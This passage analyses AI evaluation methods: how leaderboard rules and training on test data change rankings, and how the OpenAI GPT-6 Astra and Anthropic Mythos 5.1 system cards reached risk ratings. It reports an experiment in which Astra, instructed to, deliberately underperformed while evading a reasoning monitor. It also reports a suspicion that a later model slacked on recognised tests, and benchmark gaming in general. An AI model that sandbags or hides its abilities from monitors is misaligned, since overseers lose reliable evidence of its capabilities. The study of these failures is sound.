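Researchers have also recomputed rankings from published results. An early study, *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), ranked about 55 models by their mean score on different subsets of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners. The study also compared the mean and the median on 46 Atari games. The two rules ranked the systems differently, partly because a few games with very high scores dominate the mean.

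*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) compared rankings on the same tasks under different rules for combining scores. On GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, the human baseline ranked 15th by mean score but second when only first places counted, because people were still the best on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, people came first under three of the voting rules. Researchers had treated both benchmarks as evidence that models had overtaken people at these tasks, so the choice of the mean was decisive for that broader claim as well as for the order of a few models.

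Rofin and colleagues also looked for task weights that would leave a given system unbeaten in every pairwise comparison, and found them for 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE. Google's T5 needed half the weight on each of two tasks and none on the other six, which would be hard to defend in a test of general language ability.

The distinction between possible and plausible weights also matters in Sha and Zhao's *BenchScope* (2026), which analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard. On this leaderboard, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face compared 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. With 10,000 random sets of weights, the winner changed in 38% of cases, and 23 different models came first at least once. Some of those sets put almost all the weight on one benchmark, but the winner still changed in 12% of cases when the weights were closer to equal.

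Sha and Zhao trace this instability partly to duplication. They estimate how many independent things a set of tests measures with the formula

effective dimensionality = 1 ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the share of the variation in scores that one independent pattern explains. Six unrelated tests with equal variation would give 6, and six tests that all ranked the models alike would give 1. The leaderboard's value is 1.7. Two of its benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, have a rank correlation of 0.96, so the average nearly counts one ability twice. Dropping MMLU-Pro is therefore a reasonable change, and it moves the leader down to fourth place. But nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. MMLU-Pro is decisive for the claim that one model is the best, but hardly matters for the claim that it is among the best.

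*AI Cartography* (2026) re-estimated leaderboard positions from a general ability factor and found a similar contrast. Only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, while about 90% stayed in the top 10%.

Other recent tests found little effect:

- *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, ranks 26 models by a harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses heavily. Under this rule, scores of 80, 80 and 20 give 40, compared with 60 for an ordinary mean. Switching to the ordinary or the geometric mean moved no model by more than three places.
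- *CreativityPrism* (2025) compared four ways of averaging scores or ranks. No model moved more than five places, and the same eight stayed at the top.
- *StoreBench* (2026), in which models run a simulated online shop, tried three sets of weights. The top four never changed. When reliability counted for 40% instead of 20%, GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had led it by 0.552 to 0.538.

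These results are compatible with the less stable ones because a change of rule mostly reorders models whose scores were already close. A leaderboard with thousands of entries, many of them variants of the same few models, has far more near-ties at the top than a comparison of seven models. The rule can also matter when the ranking barely changes. In *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing conversations, different ways of combining scores left the ranking fairly stable but changed the scores dramatically. That would matter much more to someone comparing a score with a fixed threshold than to someone reading a leaderboard.

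### How hard it is to rig a leaderboard

Developers can also raise a model's rank by training it on the test data for particular tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first.

For the mean, the answer is simple. Let m be the number of tasks, Δ the gap between the model's mean and the leader's, and G₁, G₂ and so on the points the model could gain on each task, starting with the largest. The developer needs the smallest k for which

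G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ m × Δ.

Suppose a model averages 60 on ten tasks and the leader averages 68. The model needs 10 × 8 = 80 more points to match the leader. If its two lowest scores are 50 and 55, training it to perfect scores on those two tasks would add 50 + 45 = 95 points, enough to pass the leader.

With the median, by contrast, a score helps only if it rises past the best median among the rivals. Under the mean win rate, a model's result on each task is the share of models it matches or beats, and the leaderboard averages those shares. This rule gives nearly the same ranking as the average rank. Finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every possible leaderboard. That offers little protection in practice, since the researchers solved the problem exactly for real benchmarks with standard software.

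They did this for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, assuming that a model trained on a task would get a perfect score on it. The table shows the median number of tasks needed across all the models.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

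The mean win rate is the hardest to rig because it limits what a model can gain from each task. A middling model already beats about half of its rivals on a typical task, so a perfect score can raise its win rate on that task by only about 50 percentage points. To catch a leader that beats nearly every rival on nearly every task, the model would have to train on almost all of the tasks. When raw scores are averaged instead, a perfect score may be far above the leader's, and the difference makes up for tasks on which the model remains behind.

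Most models are too weak for anyone to try this with, so the figures for strong contenders matter more. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the leader, could come first under the mean with training on five subjects or fewer. Under the mean win rate, only the leader could. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could do it under the mean, 22 under the mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. The rule with the highest median therefore doesn't always protect best against a strong rival.

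All these numbers are for a case where cheating works unusually well. Leaked questions may raise a score by less, and training on them can make a model worse at other tasks.

### The objection that disclosure invites gaming

Leaderboard operators have a reason to keep their decisive criteria secret. Developers who know which results determine the ranking can work on those and neglect the rest. The theorem for the mean supports this objection to disclosure. When the weights are unequal, the best tasks to target are those where weight multiplied by possible gain is largest, so a developer that knows the weights can choose better than one that has to guess.

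Keeping the rule for combining scores secret gives only limited protection against developers tuning their models to it. If a leaderboard publishes task scores and totals, and the total is a weighted average, readers can usually calculate the weights once the leaderboard lists as many models as tasks. If it hides the task scores too, readers can't tell why one model is ahead of another. Even without knowing the weights, a developer can guess that its model has the most room to improve on the tasks where it scores lowest.

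An operator can instead publish the rule and protect the questions, since a developer can't train on test data it doesn't have. Artificial Analysis does this in part, publishing its weights and keeping many of its tests private. However, outsiders can't check private questions for errors, and developers can still train on similar ones. The operator can also choose a rule that makes cheating harder. Under the mean win rate, a developer that knows everything about BIG-Bench Hard would still typically have to train on 22 of its 24 tasks, and that much leaked data would be easier to detect. The drawback of the mean win rate is that adding a new model can change the order of two others.

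The objection is weakest when a developer evaluates its own model. The developer already knows which results are decisive, so omitting them from its report hides them only from readers.

### Users who want different things

Some leaderboards use people's votes instead of test scores. On LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a quality score θ and assumes that

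probability that x beats y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ_x − θ_y))).

When users differ in their preferences, this method behaves like an average of ranks, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). It may not rank first a model that would beat every other one head to head, and adding similar models can change the winner. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that users can also manipulate such rankings by voting strategically.

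*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem that remains even if everyone votes honestly. In its example, two populations of users rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. In the second, tastes are more mixed and everyone's favourite is a, b or c, but the votes between any two models split the same way as in the first. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the models from a to f in both populations. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

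A condition called local stability can detect this. For the top k models on a leaderboard, no more than 1/k of users should prefer any one model outside the group to every model in it. The limit for a top three is 33%. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the ranking fails the condition. Replacing c with f would make the top three locally stable.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested this with simulated users based on LMArena data, with 20 models and a group of users for each of 20 types of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking broke the limit for the top four and top five when users within each group had similar tastes. Their own two methods stayed within it at every list length. Their mathematical guarantee for a single shortlist is much looser, at about 16 times the limit, so it rules out no outcome for lists of 16 models or fewer. The case for using these methods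 on short lists therefore depends on the simulation. Using the methods also requires choosing which pairs of models each user sees, so LMArena couldn't simply apply them to votes it has already collected.

### What a leaderboard would have to publish

To justify the method, a leaderboard's operator would first have to state what the ranking is for, because the choice of rule depends on it. Rofin and colleagues suggest counting first places if users want the best system for each task, a Borda count (equivalent to the average rank) if every position matters, and a rule that penalises last places if they want to avoid bad results. When the ranking serves several groups, the operator could ask them what they value. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, describes how to turn people's choices between hypothetical systems into weights, though he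 has not tested the method on a real benchmark.

The leaderboard would also need to publish every model's score on every task, so that readers can combine the scores in other ways. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) goes further and publishes results for individual prompts. Since few readers will recalculate the ranking themselves, the operator should also publish a sensitivity analysis covering the tasks, the weights and the type of average. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* lists how each country's rank changes when each indicator is removed in turn. It also acknowledges that its weights and type of average matter for some countries, particularly those in the middle of the ranking.

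If reasonable rules disagree about the winner, the operator can publish a shortlist. Gordienko and colleagues recommend the smallest group of models in which each one beats every model outside the group by majority. This narrowed the choice on 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets without a clear winner. The operator can also name no winner. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports its results by type of ability and in two versions. One uses the original scores, which show how hard each ability is for the models. The other uses min-max normalisation, which makes the models easier to compare but makes the results depend on which models took part.

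HELM explained that it began with the mean win rate because its tests used different scales, which made their scores hard to average. HELM Capabilities switched to mean scores in 2025 because the win rate depended on which other models were in the table and was sensitive to small differences in scores. Gordienko and colleagues published their rigging results after that decision. A leaderboard that chooses mean scores now would also have to explain why it accepts a rule that is easier to game, for instance because it keeps its questions private.

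## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: counting tests in biology and a demonstration in cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The accompanying *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. These levels, of which Critical is the highest, come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that links dangerous abilities to required safeguards. In biology, OpenAI counted how many test scores passed their thresholds. In cybersecurity, it also tested whether the model could break into real software.

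### The promise of 2025

OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish what it had tested before a major release, the results in each category of risk, its reasoning for the deployment decision, and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it also promised to keep publishing its findings with every frontier model. The Astra card applies the 2025 framework's thresholds in almost the same words, so it seems fair to judge the card by the promise in that framework. OpenAI has since added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the card's levels come from the older policy.

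OpenAI may still redact or summarise what it publishes, for example to protect its intellectual property, and it never promised to say which test results its conclusions depended on. A card that listed dozens of results and added a sentence of reasoning would arguably keep the promise.

The framework does describe who decides and how. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for automated tests in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, receives the results and makes a "holistic judgment" about the model's level, which no fixed number of passed tests determines. The group can also ask for deeper work, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects its recommendations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticizes the policy for including almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers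 have to look for them in the system cards.

### Three tests out of four

A model reaches the High level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down. It therefore uses four tests of those skills.

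| Test | What it measures | Threshold | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions about laboratory problems, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions about errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on experience | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
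| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions about errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI adjusts the scores by counting each refusal as a correct answer. With this adjustment, Astra passes three of the four tests, and OpenAI concludes that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. On the raw scores, Astra passes only two, the virology test and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI also says that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra passes one of the two remaining tests, whether or not refusals count as correct.

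Whether this matters depends on how many passes OpenAI requires, which it doesn't state in the card. The best evidence is in an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both passed the virology test and TroubleshootingBench but failed the other two tests, and OpenAI treats both as High. This suggests that two passes are enough. If so, Astra would have kept its rating without the refusal adjustment, and the third pass was not decisive. However, OpenAI gives only one score per test in the appendix and doesn't state whether the scores include the adjustment. If they exclude it, counting a few refusals as successes could give GPT-6 Sol a third pass too, because it missed the tacit knowledge threshold by only 0.8 points.

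Saturation is also a weaker reason to discount a test here than in a ranking, because even a saturated test can show that a model does better than most experts. OpenAI doesn't explain why it thinks TroubleshootingBench is close to saturation when Astra's adjusted score is only 63%. Ambiguous questions or strict grading could put the practical maximum well below 100%, but then OpenAI would need to state that maximum.

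The thresholds have a clear basis, but it differs between tests. For three tests, OpenAI used the estimated score of an expert at the 80th percentile, based on 36 virologists for the virology test, 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, that estimate depends on roughly the third- or fourth-best score. The small sample hardly matters for virology, because even Astra's raw score is 1.8 times the threshold. For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI used the experts' most common answer to each question. This standard is usually harder to meet, because a vote cancels out individual mistakes. Passing this test therefore probably means more than passing one of the others, but a simple count gives them equal weight.

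All four tests compare the model with experts on written questions, and none shows whether a novice who followed its advice would succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it writes that further laboratory uplift studies may change its conclusion. That is close to a falsification condition, but OpenAI doesn't say how low a result would have to be to change the conclusion. The tests also don't cover chemistry. OpenAI applies its biology results to the whole category because biological threats could do more damage.

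### Counting refusals as correct answers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions. If a test counts refusals as wrong answers, it understates the model's abilities, and someone who gets around the refusals will find abilities the test missed. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. For the High tests, the card uses the adjustment, which OpenAI describes as a conservative upper bound.

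Suppose a model answers a share r of the questions correctly and refuses a share f. There are three obvious ways to score it:

- raw score = r
- score on the questions it answered = r ÷ (1 − f)
- score with refusals counted as correct = r + f

The middle figure is what the model would have scored if it knew as much about the refused questions as about the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra independently, scores refusals this way.

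On the tacit knowledge test, Astra's raw score is 38 out of 60. Its adjusted score is 54, because the adjustment counts 16 refused questions as correct. To reach the threshold of 48 without the adjustment, Astra would have had to answer 10 of those 16 correctly. It got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or 86%, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16. Random guessing among four options would have yielded about four, for a total of 42, a clear fail. It is therefore reasonable to guess that Astra would have passed, unless the questions it refused were much harder than the ones it answered. They may have been, because the most sensitive questions may also be the most specialised. The middle method also gives three passes out of four, so the choice between the two corrections was not decisive.

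Because the upper bound counts refusals as correct, a model's score rises when it refuses more, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. For example, a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly misses the 80% threshold. If its developer then trains it to refuse a random half of the questions, its raw score drops to 35%, but its adjusted score rises to 85%, and it passes the threshold with the same knowledge.

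Something like this happened with Astra, which refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. Refusal rates can also change quickly. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio found that an early variant of that later model rarely refused one sensitive task, and an updated variant refused it every time. Counting refusals as successes would have given the updated variant a perfect score on that task.

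The adjustment still errs in the right direction for a precaution. A false alarm leads OpenAI to add some unnecessary safeguards and leaves some researchers without an answer, but a missed danger could be far worse. However, the adjusted scores don't reliably show whether one model is more capable than the last, and if refusals keep increasing, almost every model will pass. OpenAI publishes the raw and adjusted scores side by side, so readers can see how much of each result comes from refusals.

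A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, largely avoids the problem. Anthropic uses such models, and OpenAI used one for most of its Critical biology tests. They are not a perfect substitute, because removing refusals can alter a model in other ways. On one of those tests, which involves making predictions about a human protein, OpenAI's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40.

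### No test above the Critical threshold

In biology, whether Astra is Critical matters more than whether it is High. OpenAI already had High safeguards in place from earlier models, but for a Critical model it committed in 2025 to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

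The card reports four tests in which the model predicts the results of biological experiments. Astra's scores are the closest to the threshold that any version of it achieved.

| What the model predicts | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells perform | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How viral and animal proteins interact | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
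| Which mutations appear in bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 |

Because Astra crossed none of the thresholds, OpenAI concludes that it does not need to treat the model as Critical. It argues that a low score on the protein test is reassuring because predicting small changes to a well-studied protein, with about half of the measurements supplied, is easier than designing something new. A model that does the easier task badly probably can't do the harder one. OpenAI gives less justification than this for most of the tests in the card. The argument would fail if someone could make up for the model's poor predictions in another way.

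The thresholds are less well supported. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says three were difficult to set. For those three it used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the test on bacterial viruses. For the virus shells it relied on guidance from experts inside and outside the company. The card gives the thresholds, but not the questions the experts answered or how far they disagreed. If a few of the 14 had suggested 0.35 for the protein test, Astra would be above the level those experts considered worrying.

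Astra would reach the first three thresholds if OpenAI lowered them by 12%, a third and 40% respectively. The fourth test uses a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural and the score is an average, Astra gave the mutations that appeared about one twenty-fourth of the probability it needed to pass. The virus shell test is therefore the most likely to be decisive. With a threshold of 0.5, Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol would all pass it, but OpenAI hasn't said whether passing one test out of four would make a model Critical.

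The four tests also cover only part of the definition. OpenAI lists creative ideation and laboratory automation among the main obstacles to a Critical threat, but none of these tests measures either.

### Changing the tests between models

Only one of the four Critical tests, the one on virus shells, had been used on earlier models. OpenAI introduced the other three with Astra and, for good reasons, retired two older tests after reporting their results a final time. In the one on protein binding, some interim versions of the model had inferred part of the answer from a variable name in the test's software. The one on DNA design checked answers against another AI model's predictions, so a high score might have come from matching that model's mistakes.

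A developer that replaces tests after seeing the results could choose replacements that lead to a convenient conclusion. OpenAI says it had been working on the replacements before it began testing Astra. Pre-registering the tests and thresholds in a dated public list would have let outsiders confirm this.

Replacing the tests was not decisive for Astra, which scored below every threshold in both the old and new sets. On the retired tests, it scored 0.0% against a threshold of 30% and 11.27% against a threshold of 90%. The new tests do make the model appear closer to Critical. Astra's scores were 0% and 13% of the old thresholds, but about two thirds of the threshold on the new protein test and 60% on protein interactions. A chart of OpenAI's progress towards the Critical level based on these fractions would show a sudden leap in September 2026, caused entirely by the new tests.

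OpenAI reduced the problem by also running the new tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship, so readers can compare the two models on the same tasks. Astra did better than Sol on the human protein, slightly better on protein interactions, about the same on virus shells and worse on bacterial viruses. This suggests little overall change in biological design ability, though two models are too few to show a trend.

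Each protein-binding question had five candidates, one of them correct. A model that picked at random would have been right about 20% of the time, unless the scoring required more than finding the correct candidate. The score of 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6% are both below that level. Low scores like these need careful interpretation because they may reflect how the models approached the task more than what they know.

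### A demonstration in cybersecurity

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity abilities. This was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models became more capable in biology. A serious suspicion is enough for OpenAI to apply safeguards, and it needs evidence of safety to remove them. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

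A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in many well-protected and important systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra meets, but its summary of the model's abilities closely follows the first.

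OpenAI distrusts the most striking number in the evidence, Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. Because the flaws were already public, Astra's training data may have included descriptions of them, a problem called contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory.

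OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra scored 31.5% on it, GPT-6 Sol 5.5% and GPT-6 Luna zero. The fall from 100% to 31.5% doesn't measure the contamination, because the two tests are scored differently. ExploitBench combines five attempts and gives partial credit, while the new figure is the rate of complete success. If Astra had a 31.5% chance on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five tries 85% of the time. But the new test separates the models much better. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on the original, not far behind Astra, but on the new flaws Astra succeeded nearly six times as often.

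Benchmarks built from known flaws can't directly show that a model can find unknown ones. To test this, OpenAI had Astra look for flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The company's experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to try again on that version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

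These results seem decisive. The conclusion would still stand without the perfect ExploitBench score, but removing the two demonstrations would weaken the evidence about unknown flaws. Astra came across two such flaws during the new benchmark and succeeded against 10 of 22 targets in a set of internal challenges. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, it also exploited unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI doesn't rank its evidence this way and says only that the whole investigation led to its conclusion.

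### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong instructions, allowed too little time or provided poor tools. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, where it treats the result of every capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Even under perfect conditions, a model that fails 20 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. An attacker who made 50 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. So the lack of a successful attack on fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests could not offset the successes that OpenAI had observed.

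A demonstration can also mislead if a person helped, if the target was weaker than it looked, or if the model remembered the answer. OpenAI's procedure addresses each of these problems. The second browser run matters most here, because the first was against a weakened target and would not have met the definition. Outsiders can't check the work, because OpenAI has withheld the product names and attack details while the products' makers fix the flaws. That is a sensible reason, but it means readers must rely on OpenAI's account of how well protected the targets were.

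The definition also requires success against "many" systems, which a demonstration on two products can't establish alone. OpenAI mentions "several" supervised evaluations and describes two of them, without saying whether any others failed. The number of failures doesn't affect the claim that Astra can break into a hardened system, but to judge whether it can break into many, readers would need to know how many targets it tried. The benchmarks add some evidence because they cover a wider range of software, though most of it is less well protected.

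OpenAI had to rely on the weaker kind of evidence when it placed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna below the Critical level. It reports only automated tests for them, in which GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did worse. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group found this sufficient "based on the totality of the evidence". That may well be right, since both models were far behind Astra on the new flaws, but OpenAI does not report giving either model days to attack a real browser.

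Low scores are even harder to interpret if a model can deliberately underperform. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperformed deliberately in the safety tests. But OpenAI's framework calls for either a method that overcomes deliberate underperformance or a conservative upper bound. Counting refusals as successes provides such a bound only for questions that a model openly declines, not for those it gets wrong on purpose.

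This affects some of OpenAI's conclusions more than others. The Critical rating in cybersecurity is based on what Astra did, so a hidden ability could only increase the risk. The ratings below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement are based on what it failed to do, so they could be too low if it hid an ability. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a review on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction. The reviewer mostly believes the Critical finding but considers some of OpenAI's claims about what Astra can't do unjustified.

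### From a capability level to a release

A Critical rating does not by itself prevent a release. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group must also judge whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, during development and afterwards. For Astra, OpenAI considered the danger that criminals would misuse the model and the danger that the model would attack systems on its own initiative. The company strengthened its monitoring, limited access to the most advanced functions and delayed parts of the model's development before it decided that the protections were sufficient.

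The evidence on safeguards was therefore at least as decisive for the release as the evidence on capabilities, and the public sees less of it. OpenAI's leadership used an internal Safeguards Report, which the card summarizes without the details that might help attackers. Elsewhere, the card reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity requests designed to trick it into giving harmful help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't say what rate would have been too low. The framework calls for a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, so OpenAI may have such numbers internally. The card gives much of the reasoning that the company promised in 2025, but readers can't tell which safeguard result, if worse, would have stopped the release.

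### AI self-improvement and the November card

A model is High in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI ran five tests on Astra, and the one it ties most clearly to this level consists of 41 real faults in its own research experiments. Each had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra found the cause of 32, or 78.05%, which OpenAI says is below the indicative threshold for High. The text of the card doesn't give that threshold, and an appendix says Astra is below the Critical threshold on this test, so it is unclear which level the test is for.

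OpenAI explains that debugging should count because a model can do it without building anything new, so the company expects progress there to be an early sign of wider research ability. A model that hasn't made that progress probably lacks the wider ability too. Astra did well at another task, writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how to weigh that result against the debugging score.

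A mistake here would have had limited consequences. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating in self-improvement requires only a security standard that Astra had to meet anyway because of its High rating in biology.

The rating changed two and a half months later with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, which covers the next versions of Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol as below High. OpenAI used the same five tests as in September, so the results are directly comparable. It now calls debugging and chip programming "Initial Stage" tests and the other three "Secondary Stage". One of the secondary tests, on training a small language model faster, showed what Mowshowitz calls a huge jump. He doubts that the five tests alone give a full picture, but finds them good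 enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

The November card also shows which tests could have been decisive, a distinction readers had to infer in September. For each level in biology and self-improvement, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to assess the level from "additional informational assessments", and it makes a similar division in cybersecurity.

In biology the rating stayed at High. According to Mowshowitz, scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests. He suspects that the model recognised the tests and made less effort, but the scores alone can't confirm or rule this out. OpenAI has begun to examine obstacles that the September tests missed. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes new tests of whether a model can invent methods in computational biology, predict which hypotheses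 an experiment will support and carry out simulated laboratory work. OpenAI labels all of them exploratory.

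## Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1: expert judgement outweighs benchmark scores

OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra below its highest level in biology because the model crossed none of the relevant thresholds. According to its system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 reached at least one of Anthropic's marks on each of the two automated tests related to new biological weapons. Anthropic still placed the model below its threshold for that ability because experts who worked with it had found weaknesses that the tests didn't measure. Anthropic also relied mainly on the experience of people who used the model to judge that it can't automate AI research.

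### From test thresholds to overall risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, contained numerical thresholds. Anthropic later dropped a promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, as Shapero reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). In February 2026, it explained that the industry had not reached the consensus about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

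This argument supports dropping a promise to pause unilaterally, but it doesn't explain why a company should rely less on test scores. A developer could keep fixed thresholds for rating its models and decide separately whether to pause. Anthropic gives a better reason in the Mythos 5.1 card, where it admits that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed even the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses this threshold, called CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

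An overall risk assessment lets Anthropic leave that question open, whereas a yes-or-no threshold would require an answer before Anthropic knew which safeguards to apply. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, then judges that the remaining risk with its safeguards is low but not negligible. Its conclusion is a level of risk, which depends on both the safeguards and the model's capabilities. If the safeguards are already in place, Anthropic may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

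Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, objects that the new policy abandons the company's commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who listed sacrifices the company had made, such as filtering biology requests aggressively and delaying the release of Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations forced some of them. The list is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the company cares about safety, but a weaker one to Calvin, because outsiders can't tell from past choices what result would make the company stop in future.

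### Rewording the threshold for new weapons

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns weapons that nobody has made before. It originally covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors develop them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By August 2026 Anthropic had changed the criterion to whether AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model now crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

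The new wording may have been decisive. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, it called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. In August it again accepted that its models might provide significant uplift, but found that they did not meet the new definition. If the standard were still "significantly help", that possible uplift would bring the models very close to meeting it, depending on how Anthropic applied the rest of the definition.

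Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change. "Significantly help" is vague, because a good search engine helps too, and the new wording specifies whom evaluators should compare the model with. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the new definitions as more specific. But they may also be harder to meet, because replacing a leading expert is much harder than helping one. Anthropic could have shown how much of the conclusion came from the change by rating its current models under both wordings.

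### Two tests that the model passed

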